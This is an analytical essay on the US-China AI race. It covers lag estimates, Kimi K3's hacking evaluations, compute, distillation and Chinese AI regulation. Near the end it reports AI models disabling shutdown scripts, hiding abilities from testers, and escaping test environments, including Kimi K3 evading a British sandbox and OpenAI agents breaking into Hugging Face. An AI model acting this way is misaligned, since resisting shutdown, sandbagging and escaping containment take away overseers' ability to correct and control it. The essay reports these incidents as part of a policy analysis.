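The hacking example is much better, because a few months can be enough to carry out an attack or prepare for one. Anthropic says that with access to its Mythos Preview model, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a hostile government had received the model first, it could have exploited such bugs before anyone fixed them. That could do enormous damage, but the advantage would shrink once defenders had a similar model.

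There is also good evidence that AI helps armies. *The Great AI Game* (Späth, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's Maven targeting system helped planners select more than 1,000 Iranian targets within 24 hours in February 2026. In tests, a team of 20 people using Maven matched the speed and efficiency of the 2,000-person team that selected targets in the 2003 Iraq war. But this compares an army that has AI with one that doesn't. Two armies with models a few months apart would be much more evenly matched, and the one that had done more to build AI into its operations could well have the advantage.

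A short lead becomes far more dangerous if the country behind can never recover. Chris Brose, president of the defense company Anduril, makes this case in *The AI danger that matters most?* (Thiessen, 2026). According to the column, if the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in missiles, America could have built more of its own. But better AI builds better AI, so Brose thinks a country that falls behind may find it "impossible" to catch up. Anduril sells autonomous weapons and would profit from a faster buildup, but the mechanism is plausible.

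The gap could become more serious even if it stayed the same length. If China remained six months behind while AI made research ten times faster, it would be behind by what used to be five years of progress.

So far, imitation has kept leads short. Späth finds that open-weight models have consistently caught up with the frontier within months, though he still thinks the contest between the United States and China will have a single winner. But people did most AI research during that period, so the pattern can't rule out what Brose fears.

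A few months' lead would become domination only if AI sped up research dramatically, rivals failed to copy the results, and the leader turned them into working weapons in time. The leader would also have to keep control of its own systems. Bauschard points out that Amodei warns about AI escaping human control, yet assumes that China's AI would remain under the state's control. If China lost control of a superintelligence, it could not use it to dominate anyone, and other countries would be in danger too.

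The fourth premise is therefore well supported if "very bad" means serious damage to American security, but much more speculative if it means Chinese domination of the world.

### Weighing the two risks

Suppose a rule lowers the chance that the United States keeps its lead by *a* percentage points, and lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by *b* points. Let *L* be the harm of losing the lead and *C* the harm of the catastrophe. Leaving aside the rule's other costs and benefits, rejecting it pays only if

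*a* × *L* > *b* × *C*

As an illustration, the rule might cut the chance of keeping the lead by 2 percentage points and the chance of catastrophe by 1 point. Rejecting the rule would then be better only if losing the lead were more than half as bad as the catastrophe (2 × *L* > *C*).

If the catastrophe is human extinction, that condition is hard to meet. Someone who thinks a Chinese lead is more than half as bad as extinction should choose a coin flip between extinction and no harm over a certain Chinese lead. Hardly anyone would take that bet to protect America's share of the chip market, but someone who expected a Chinese lead to result in a permanent worldwide dictatorship might.

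The condition is much easier to meet if the rule only prevents smaller disasters. California's SB 53 sets its threshold for a catastrophe far below extinction, and losing the lead could plausibly be much worse than an incident that just meets that threshold.

The probabilities matter as much as the values. If the same rule reduced the chance of extinction by only 0.1 points, losing the lead would have to be just one-twentieth as bad as extinction to justify rejecting the rule. Marc Andreessen's view that extinction risk is imaginary amounts to setting *b* at zero. Trump has said that winning would help address the risks from AI, which implies that a rule that made America lose the lead could even make a catastrophe more likely.

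Amodei's claim about careless Chinese projects is a reason to take that possibility seriously. Suppose, again only for illustration, that a catastrophe is 20 percentage points more likely if China leads. A rule that makes losing the lead 2 points more likely then adds 0.4 points of catastrophic risk. Because the rule also removes 1 point, it reduces the risk by 0.6 points overall. Rejecting the rule is better if losing the lead, apart from that added risk, is more than 30 percent as bad as the catastrophe.

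However, an American lead has dangers of its own, which reduce *L*, the amount by which a Chinese lead would be worse than an American one. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it believed US companies were close to AGI. The more likely such a conflict is, the less there is to gain from staying far ahead.

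Some safety rules might help the United States keep its lead. A developer required to protect its models' parameters from theft is less likely to lose them to a Chinese competitor. If a rule prevents enough theft to make up for any delay it causes, it involves no trade-off between safety and the US lead, however bad a Chinese lead would be.

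## How far behind the United States is China?

In most 2026 tests covering many skills, the best Chinese models were four to nine months behind the best American models, measured by public release date. The gap was a few weeks or less in some kinds of coding, but American models were still far ahead in hacking. The race argument's first premise, that China is close behind, is therefore broadly right. The exact gap still matters because it determines how long the United States could delay without losing its lead.

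### From test scores to months

Analysts convert test scores into months by comparing when each country first reached the same score. Suppose the best American model scores 110 in April and 120 in July, and a Chinese model first scores 110 in September. China is then five months behind, because an American model reached that score in April. If a Chinese model first scores 120 the following January, the gap at that score is six months.

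In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) distinguishes two gaps. The backward-looking gap is how long ago US models reached the level Chinese models have now, and the forward-looking gap is how long Chinese models will take to reach the current US level. Most published estimates are of the backward-looking gap, since the forward-looking gap has to be forecast. But the forward-looking gap matters more for the race argument, because it is how long the United States would have a new capability to itself. The two can differ a lot if Chinese developers speed up or run short of chips.

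Developers release models only every few weeks or months, and a Chinese model rarely gets exactly the same score as an American one, so the lag has to be estimated. One method is to find the American models that scored just above and just below the Chinese model and report their release dates as a range. Another is to draw a trend line through each country's best models and measure the time between the lines. Trend lines smooth out a single lucky release, but they would also hide a real breakthrough until more models achieved similar results.

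### CAISI's tests

In September 2025 CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. The best American model won on almost all of them. Its advantage was largest in software engineering and hacking, where it solved over 20 percent more tasks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that DeepSeek was "trailing far behind," though CAISI did not estimate the gap in months.

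Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking that November. CAISI found it to be the most capable Chinese model at the time, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1. Its results were very uneven. Kimi scored 93 percent on a mathematics contest, compared with 92 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5, but solved only 40 percent of one set of hacking challenges, while GPT-5 solved 74 percent.

The estimate in months came with DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI (2026) concluded in May that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier, performing much like GPT-5. It used a version of item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare students who answer questions of different difficulty. Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

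p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty therefore solves it half the time. CAISI chose the capability and difficulty values that best fit all the results, then converted the capabilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, the formula gives GPT-5.5 a success rate of about 93 percent.

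CAISI tested V4 on nine benchmarks in five fields. For the trend lines behind the eight-month figure, it used 16 benchmarks and 35 models.

One objection is that outsiders cannot check two of the nine benchmarks, because their tasks are not public. These are ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, and PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another language. CAISI weighted the fields equally, and the benchmarks equally within each field, so these two make up 30 percent of the overall comparison. V4 did badly on both, scoring 44 percent on PortBench against GPT-5.5's 78 percent. On the six public tests in science, mathematics and ordinary software engineering, it was never more than seven percentage points behind.

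Private tests are useful, however, because a developer may have trained its model on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which would inflate its score. CAISI also chose its tests before it saw the results. V4 also trailed on a third test, a set of hacking challenges from a university training platform, with 32 percent against 71. That score is less certain than the others because CAISI estimated it from a sample of the tasks.

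DeepSeek's V4 looked much closer to American models on the tests the company chose. CAISI interpreted those results as showing that V4 was about as capable as American models that were only two months old, compared with a gap of eight months on other tests.

### Open-weight models and leaderboards

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Britain's counterpart to CAISI, estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. This measures China's lag only indirectly, because other countries also publish open-weight models and some Chinese companies keep their best models closed. However, the strongest open-weight models in mid-2026 were Chinese.

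The gap looks even smaller on leaderboards. Stanford's AI Index for 2026 put the best American model 2.7 percent ahead of the best Chinese one on a leaderboard, which Rogelberg (2026) reported under the headline *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI*. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), Bloomberg's research arm, Bloomberg Intelligence, found a gap of 6 percent in June, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, reported a gap of around 3 percent in October.

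Converting a percentage like this into months requires knowing how fast scores are rising. The percentage also depends heavily on how hard the questions are. In CAISI's tests, V4 trailed GPT-5.5 by three points on one mathematics contest, where both scored above 95 percent, and by 34 points on PortBench. If a leaderboard contains many tasks that every good model can do, the leading models will have similar scores.

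### Kimi K3

Moonshot's next big release, Kimi K3, made many people think that the US lead had gone. It came out on July 16, 2026, and its 2.8 trillion parameters made it by far the largest open-weight model. In blind comparisons of front-end coding run by the evaluator Arena, it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Fable 5 had come out 37 days before Kimi K3, and GPT-5.6 Sol only seven. Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model as powerful as Fable until early 2027.

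Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared that the "commanding lead in advanced AI is gone." In a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI," Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model had overturned the conventional wisdom that China was six to eight months behind. He said the gap was now "something approaching a matter of weeks," as quoted in Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

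The day after the release, David Sacks complained about data center bans and approval requirements and wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race," according to Axios. He wanted "permissionless innovation," which he said had won America the internet, while "addressing risks in a targeted way."

K3 was a strong model. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and by scaling01's count K3 beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. It was also among the best at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, which is useful for AI research. But 24 of the 35 benchmarks tested vision or agentic work (tasks a model carries out over many steps with little supervision). None tested hacking, biology or chemistry, and they included little serious mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro,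 a seven-month-old model.

A week after the release, the British and American governments published a joint test of its hacking skills, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). It had two main parts:

- **Building attacks from known flaws.** Each model received 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and tried to turn them into working attacks. K3 scored 32 percent. The Decoder gives the leading American models' average as 76 percent. Those models managed to run code of their own choosing, the most serious kind of attack, in about 20 of the 41 cases, and K3 in none.
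- **Breaking into a network.** Each model tried to work through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models finished in six and seven.

This is strong evidence that K3 had not caught up in hacking, though the testers called their results preliminary. They estimated K3's overall hacking ability from the first test alone, so that estimate is less certain than those for other models. They also switched off the American models' safeguards. That was the right way to compare abilities, but it means ordinary customers could not have got the same results.

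The test also gave Americans some cause for concern. K3 did much better than GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu that had been the best open-weight model at hacking in June and reached only step 11. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A model that breaks into a weakly defended network once in ten tries is dangerous, because an attacker can keep trying.

### Why the estimates disagree

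Scaling01 measured K3 on two indexes that combine many benchmarks. K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the capabilities index of the research group Epoch AI.

The first index gives 58 percent of its weight to agentic tasks and short coding problems, which Chinese models do well on. Scaling01 considers it a good guide to everyday usefulness. Epoch's index uses item response theory, as CAISI does, so a model gets more credit for solving problems that most other models fail to solve. K3's score on Epoch's index was an early estimate from a limited number of benchmarks. If the trends continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones on the first index in late 2027 but never catch up on Epoch's.

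Both indexes could be accurate about what they measure. Performance on the hardest tasks matters more for predicting which country will automate AI research first, though K3's skill at writing code for AI chips is also relevant.

Estimates also depend on which American models are counted. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but gave it only to selected organizations. Scaling01 rates K3 well below Mythos Preview. In the analysis, the Chinese trend projected forward reaches that level around March 2027, a gap of 11 months, with a range of roughly 9 to 14. Projecting Moonshot's and Zhipu's trends separately gives a little under nine months. Anthropic's employees had a version of the model from February 24, and counting from that date would add about six weeks to the gap.

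China may have unreleased models as well. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, said it was "quite possible they have things privately that are really, really good," according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). These comparisons include only public Chinese models, so a stronger secret one would mean the real gap is smaller than they show.

### The newest estimates, and Sacks's own

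Claims that the American lead had vanished did not become the consensus. In *America and China* (Freedom Frequency, Hoover Institution, November 2026), Dan Wang called the American lead in models undisputed and put it at six to nine months. At the end of that month, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (Tom's Hardware).

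| Estimate | Date | What it compares | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI's tests | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek, as CAISI reads its figures | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek's tests | About 2 months |
| UK AISI, according to The Decoder | By July 2026 | Open-weight models | 4 to 7 months |
| Sacks, according to Axios | June 2026 | The two countries | 6 to 9 months |
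| Fedasiuk, according to Flanders-China | July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Weeks |
| scaling01, Artificial Analysis index | July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| scaling01, Epoch AI index | July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| scaling01, forecast | July 2026 | Time for China to match Mythos Preview | About 9 to 11 months |
| Wang, in Freedom Frequency | November 2026 | The two countries' leading labs | 6 to 9 months |

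Sacks's own estimates fit poorly with his argument. In 2025 he put Chinese models three to six months behind. By June 2026 he put the US lead at six to nine months. If both figures are right, the lead grew during a period in which California's SB 53 came into force. The estimates are rough, and the growth would not show that the law helped, but they don't support the idea that regulation had been shrinking the lead before K3 appeared.

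### The compute gap

The American advantage in compute is much larger than the gap in test scores suggests. Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's biggest AI data centers. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), an Epoch AI study, estimates that the campus has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

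The researchers based this estimate largely on satellite photographs. The number and size of the cooling units on the roofs indicate how much power the computers inside can use, and records of Huawei's chip sales indicate which chips were available to fill the buildings. They estimated that the site had about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older type, together equal to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. Even the top of that range would be only about an eighth of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

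Comparing only the biggest sites somewhat exaggerates the national gap, because China could have more medium-sized ones. Wang puts US compute at roughly seven times China's, and Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine times. The two countries are much closer in total data center power capacity, with 56 gigawatts in the United States and over 24 in China, according to Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*. But those figures cover all data centers, not just those used for AI, and Chinese AI chips do less computing with the same electricity.

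China's main problem is making enough good chips. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Part of the reason is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much of this memory as Huawei in 2026 but only 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese production grows. However, Nvidia will also get more computing power from each unit of memory.

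Chinese companies use domestic chips on a large scale. Cottier and Bye estimate that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible. Moonshot's Kimi K3, however, may not show what Chinese chips can do. The Decoder reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which are covered by export controls.

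China is only months behind despite having a seventh of the compute, which surprised some experts when K3 was released. Days earlier, the research firm SemiAnalysis had written that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier," according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*.

Part of the answer is that followers waste less compute on ideas that fail, because they can see what works elsewhere. Chinese labs have also had to learn to economize. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that efficiency was much more central to their research than to American companies', "largely out of necessity." He gives the example of Kimi K2 Thinking, which stores its parameters at low precision so that it needs less hardware to run.

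The compute gap matters more after the models are built. A country with more chips can run more copies of a model, serve more customers and try more research ideas at once. Parrack argues that this advantage will grow as AI does more of the work in research and the economy. Two countries with equally good models could then progress at very different speeds, and their models' test scores would not show the difference. How much of this advantage the United States gives up depends on its policy on chip sales to China, which is a separate choice from safety rules.

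### The distillation dispute

Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is another way to make up for scarce compute. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using thousands of accounts to conduct millions of exchanges with Claude and training their own models on the answers. Kratsios later accused Moonshot of distilling Fable to improve K3. In September, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale."

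There is less agreement about how much distillation helps. Reuters reported in November that an unnamed US official said Washington saw it as the main reason for China's progress, while two people familiar with Chinese development called it one factor among several. Dean Ball of OpenAI said that distillation could not explain K3's performance. This was a notable concession, because OpenAI competes with Moonshot and has blamed distillation for Chinese progress. Chan wrote that K3 "proves that Chinese AI capabilities are real."

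The Decoder suggests that K3's weakness at hacking could be a sign of distillation. Anthropic blocks requests for advanced attacks, so a model trained on Claude's answers would learn a lot about programming but little about breaking into computers. That fits the test results, but so does the simpler explanation that Moonshot concentrated on skills its customers would pay for. Blocked answers can't explain why K3 did poorly on FrontierMath, since Anthropic has no comparable reason to block mathematics.

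The dates make it unlikely that K3 got most of its abilities from Fable. Fable had been public for only 37 days when K3 came out, so it probably could have affected only the last stages of training such a large model. Earlier Claude models could have contributed for much longer. Scaling01 looked for signs of this and found that the leading Chinese labs had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025. Scaling01 treats this as weak evidence, because Chinese labs may have concentrated on the skills that the index tests.

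Distillation probably explains some of China's progress, but nobody has shown that it explains most of it. The obvious remedy is to catch the accounts that collect American models' answers, and removing American safety rules would do nothing to stop them. To the extent that China relies on distillation, slower American progress would slow China too.

### Has American regulation narrowed the gap?

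In *An open letter to David Sacks*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepted that China was closing the gap but denied that too much regulation was the cause. The timing mostly supports him. UK AISI's estimate for open-weight models was already falling from its level at the start of 2025, a year before SB 53 took effect. SB 53 also does not make developers wait for permission to release a model.

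Sacks has a better case if he means federal action. The Trump administration delayed the public release of the newest American models by several weeks in 2026 because it worried that hackers would get them, according to The Nightly. In June the Commerce Department put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Scaling01 suspects that American companies were also holding back stronger models because they were unsure what the government would allow, and that this made K3 look closer to the frontier.

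Delays of several weeks could substantially affect how close China appears when the gap is only 1.2 to 1.6 months, as it was between K3 and the American models on the Artificial Analysis index. They would account for much less of an eight-month gap. The delays mainly reduce sales, since the developers could keep using the finished models for their own research.

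## What is China aiming for, and how does it regulate its own developers?

China's main AI plans focus on spreading AI through the economy and do not make superintelligence a goal. But several Chinese company leaders want to build very advanced AI, and in 2026 official publications began to discuss the idea that AI might rapidly improve itself.

China requires a security assessment before a company offers a chatbot to the public, which none of the three US state frontier laws does. But the assessment mostly concerns banned content, and China's guidance on catastrophic risk is voluntary. So the race argument's second premise, that China will not bind its developers in a comparable way, is mostly true for the dangers that California's SB 53 addresses but false for AI regulation in general.

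### What the official plans say

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published the AI Plus initiative in August 2025. The initiative sets targets of more than 70 percent adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Transformer calls it China's most comprehensive blueprint for AI and notes that it never mentions AGI or superintelligence. Its most urgent aims are to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems. It is modeled on Internet Plus, a 2015 program to get traditional industries online.

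The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, says China will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence," which commits the government to very little. The Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, is closer to "general-purpose artificial intelligence" and suggests a technology with many uses more than a machine that outthinks people. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

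Public plans are weak evidence of what China's leaders want, since a government that hoped to dominate its rivals might well keep quiet about it. How China uses its chips is harder to hide. A state project to reach AGI by the American route would have to pool the country's scarce advanced chips, and Transformer found no concerted move to do that. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence count of nearly 1,000 large language models in China, which looks much more like a crowded market than a single state project.

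### The case that China is not racing to superintelligence

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who also co-wrote *When the Chips Are Down*, examines the story that China is racing the United States to superintelligence, and through it to lasting dominance, in a 2026 book chapter, "The Most Dangerous Fiction." He concludes that the story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors," as Rendall and colleagues quote him. He calls it dangerous partly because it could be self-fulfilling. If Americans race because they believe China is racing, China may decide that it has to race too.

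His claim is narrow, since China could compete hard for AI customers and buy AI for its army without trying to build superintelligence first.

Several China specialists support him. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that the Communist Party has long asked what AI can do for its economic, political and social goals in five years. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says Chinese developers are racing too, but toward "efficiency, adoption, and physical integration." Some of the country's best-known scientists doubt that language models will lead to AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a Beijing institute devoted to general AI, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, both argue that true AGI needs a body and must interact with the physical world.

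Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, gives a more practical explanation. Chinese labs have fewer advanced chips and less money, so betting everything on ever larger models would make little sense. China does have strong manufacturers, plenty of industrial data and many mid-level engineers, which all help put AI to use.

This explanation is convincing but less reassuring than the others. If a lack of chips is keeping China from racing, China might start once it has more chips.

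### Evidence on the other side

The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told the company's cloud conference that AGI was only the beginning and that the ultimate goal was a superintelligence able to improve itself.

By November 2026, other companies were also talking about self-improvement. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training." Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, "a very plain idea." The blogger's impression is that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence, but Wu's speech is an exception.

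Transformer replies that these companies spend only a fraction as much as their Western rivals. Zhipu had raised around $2 billion, including its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But Zhipu is a startup, whereas Alibaba said in early 2025 that it would spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years.

Lawfare reports that in 2026 the city of Beijing was taking applications for vouchers that help pay for compute, and that other local governments were offering subsidies to attract AI developers. A company could spend this money on superintelligence research or on factory software, so the subsidies fit either account of China's aims.

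Even without a race to superintelligence, Beijing would not necessarily let others decide how fast it develops AI. In The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, described AI as a "core sovereignty capability" for China and said the country was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies.

### What changed in 2026

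In September 2026 China's national cybersecurity standards committee, known as TC260, published new guidance on AI risk, the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*. The framework's preface says that AI already shows a self-accelerating tendency, because models have begun to optimize and improve themselves. It says people should watch closely whether the technology will outrun human foresight and control.

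In mid-November *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The article did not call for slowing down. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Some readers took it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

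These texts don't show which way policy will go. An official who believes in an intelligence explosion might want to prevent one, or might want China to have the first. In May a guest on ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* said that AI safety had risen much higher on the Chinese government's agenda but that leaders "haven't made up their mind on what they think of it."

There is still no good public evidence that the Chinese state is racing to superintelligence. That conclusion is less certain than it was at the end of 2025, because Chinese officials and companies are now discussing the mechanism that makes some Americans want to race.

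### What a developer must do before launch

The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 15, 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 2 exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public. The measures contain no compute threshold, so they cover a small public chatbot but not a very large model that a company uses only internally.

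A company that wants to launch a chatbot goes through these steps:

1. **Check the training data.** The data must come from lawful sources and respect intellectual property, and the company needs consent or another legal basis to use personal information.
2. **Assess the service.** Article 17 requires a security assessment of any service with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities," a phrase that can cover almost any public chatbot.
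3. **File with the regulator.** The company submits its documents through the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The rules call this filing, but a company needs to complete it before it can properly launch, so it works much like a license.
4. **Display the result.** The app must show the name of the model it uses and the filing number in a prominent place or on its product page.

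An app that merely calls a model someone else has already filed goes through a simpler registration with the local regulator.

TC260's basic security requirements, issued in 2024 and turned into a national standard the next year, describe the assessment and list 31 risks. The first group covers violations of "core socialist values," such as inciting people to subvert state power or harming national unity. The others cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine. Testers need a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and at least 90 percent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The chatbot must refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should not answer. It may refuse no more than 5 percent of another set that it should answer, so a developer can't pass by making its model avoid politics altogether.

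Many generative AI services complete the filing process. Companies had completed 1,245 filings and 955 of the simpler registrations by October 31, 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). There were 133 new filings in September and October, a little over two a day. The regulator doesn't give the number of rejections or the average wait, so these figures don't show how much the process delays a typical launch.

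### What it must do afterwards

Under the 2023 measures, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, correct the model and report it to the authorities. Inspectors can require the provider to explain its training data and algorithm.

Since September 1, 2025, providers have also had to put a visible label on AI-generated text, images, audio and video that users could mistake for human work, and to write a hidden label into the metadata of AI-generated files. Platforms that spread the content must check for those labels.

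The amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on January 1, 2026, and mentions AI for the first time. It promises state support for research and computing infrastructure and calls for better monitoring of AI risks. Concordia AI notes in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, that the change "does not create new binding obligations for AI developers," and considers this typical of a government that prefers to add AI to existing laws instead of passing a separate one. The amendments did raise the top fine to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million, for the most serious failures to protect a network or deal with banned content.

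In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents that name "operational loss of control" as a security risk. According to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, developers must become better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. Of all the 2026 additions, these guidelines come closest to a rule about dangerous behavior by the AI itself, although they carry less legal force than the 2023 measures.

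Enforcement has concentrated on labeling. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) describes labeling requirements as a main reason enforcement intensified that year. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that the CAC sanctioned Jianying, a video editor, and Jimeng AI, an image and video generator, for labeling violations. Both products belong to ByteDance, TikTok's owner, so the regulator is willing to act against a large company.

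Testing for deeper problems is less developed. A report on the new framework by the state radio broadcaster CNR, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), quotes Wang Zhiwei, an official at a technical center under the CAC, as saying that China urgently needs regular professional tests for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails. Because Wang works for the regulator, he has little reason to exaggerate these gaps.

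### Catastrophic risk

China's main document on catastrophic risk is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 has revised every September since 2024. The wording has become steadily stronger:

- **Version 1.0 (2024)** said that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself and seek power, and could end up competing with humans for control.
- **Version 2.0 (2025)** added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence, along with a new principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control." An expert commentary on the CAC's website explained that the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival.
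- **Version 3.0 (2026)** describes present models as well as future ones. Its authors cite reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of a test environment and into real systems.

Much of this could come from an American lab's safety report, but TC260 also calls promoting AI innovation and development its "first priority." It promises to study norms on catastrophic risk that countries might agree on, but it does not name a capability that would require a developer to stop.

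Wen Yuheng, a professor of AI law, told state television that the framework was guidance and not a mandatory law, but that regulators could use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies (华侨网, *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). That puts real pressure on companies in China, which depend on the regulator's goodwill to launch products. Outside safety assessments are optional. Carnegie Endowment analysts (2025) treated version 2.0's call for a national system of safety assessment as a way to improve frontier safety without heavy-handed regulation, and described the science of such tests as immature in China and elsewhere.

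The companies' safety commitments are also voluntary. Seventeen Chinese developers have signed commitments coordinated by an industry alliance, China Daily reports. In February 2025, leading institutions set up the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, according to the Carnegie Endowment. It has no power over product launches, unlike the CAC.

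Some Chinese companies have taken concrete safety measures. In the autumn of 2026, AI Safety in China reported that Zhipu had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages, that ByteDance had created a safety department, and that Moonshot had limited Kimi's ability to help with cyberattacks. Moonshot had good reason to do so, because Kimi K3's safeguards had failed in the July hacking tests and the model had got around the restrictions of a British test environment in August. The problem is not limited to Chinese models, since OpenAI agents had escaped and broken into the model repository Hugging Face a month earlier.

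### Open-weight models

Most of China's binding AI rules apply to services, which leaves a large gap for open-weight models. A company that runs a public chatbot in China has to file it with regulators, and so does anyone else who builds one on the same model. But publishing the parameters for foreigners to download is not in itself a service to the Chinese public, and the 2023 measures do not require approval for it. Once people outside China have the model, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) cannot make them label its output or keep its safeguards.

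In version 3.0, TC260 acknowledges that users may remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safeguards, and that nobody can update every copy to fix a flaw. It also criticizes closed models because outsiders cannot easily inspect their safety rules.

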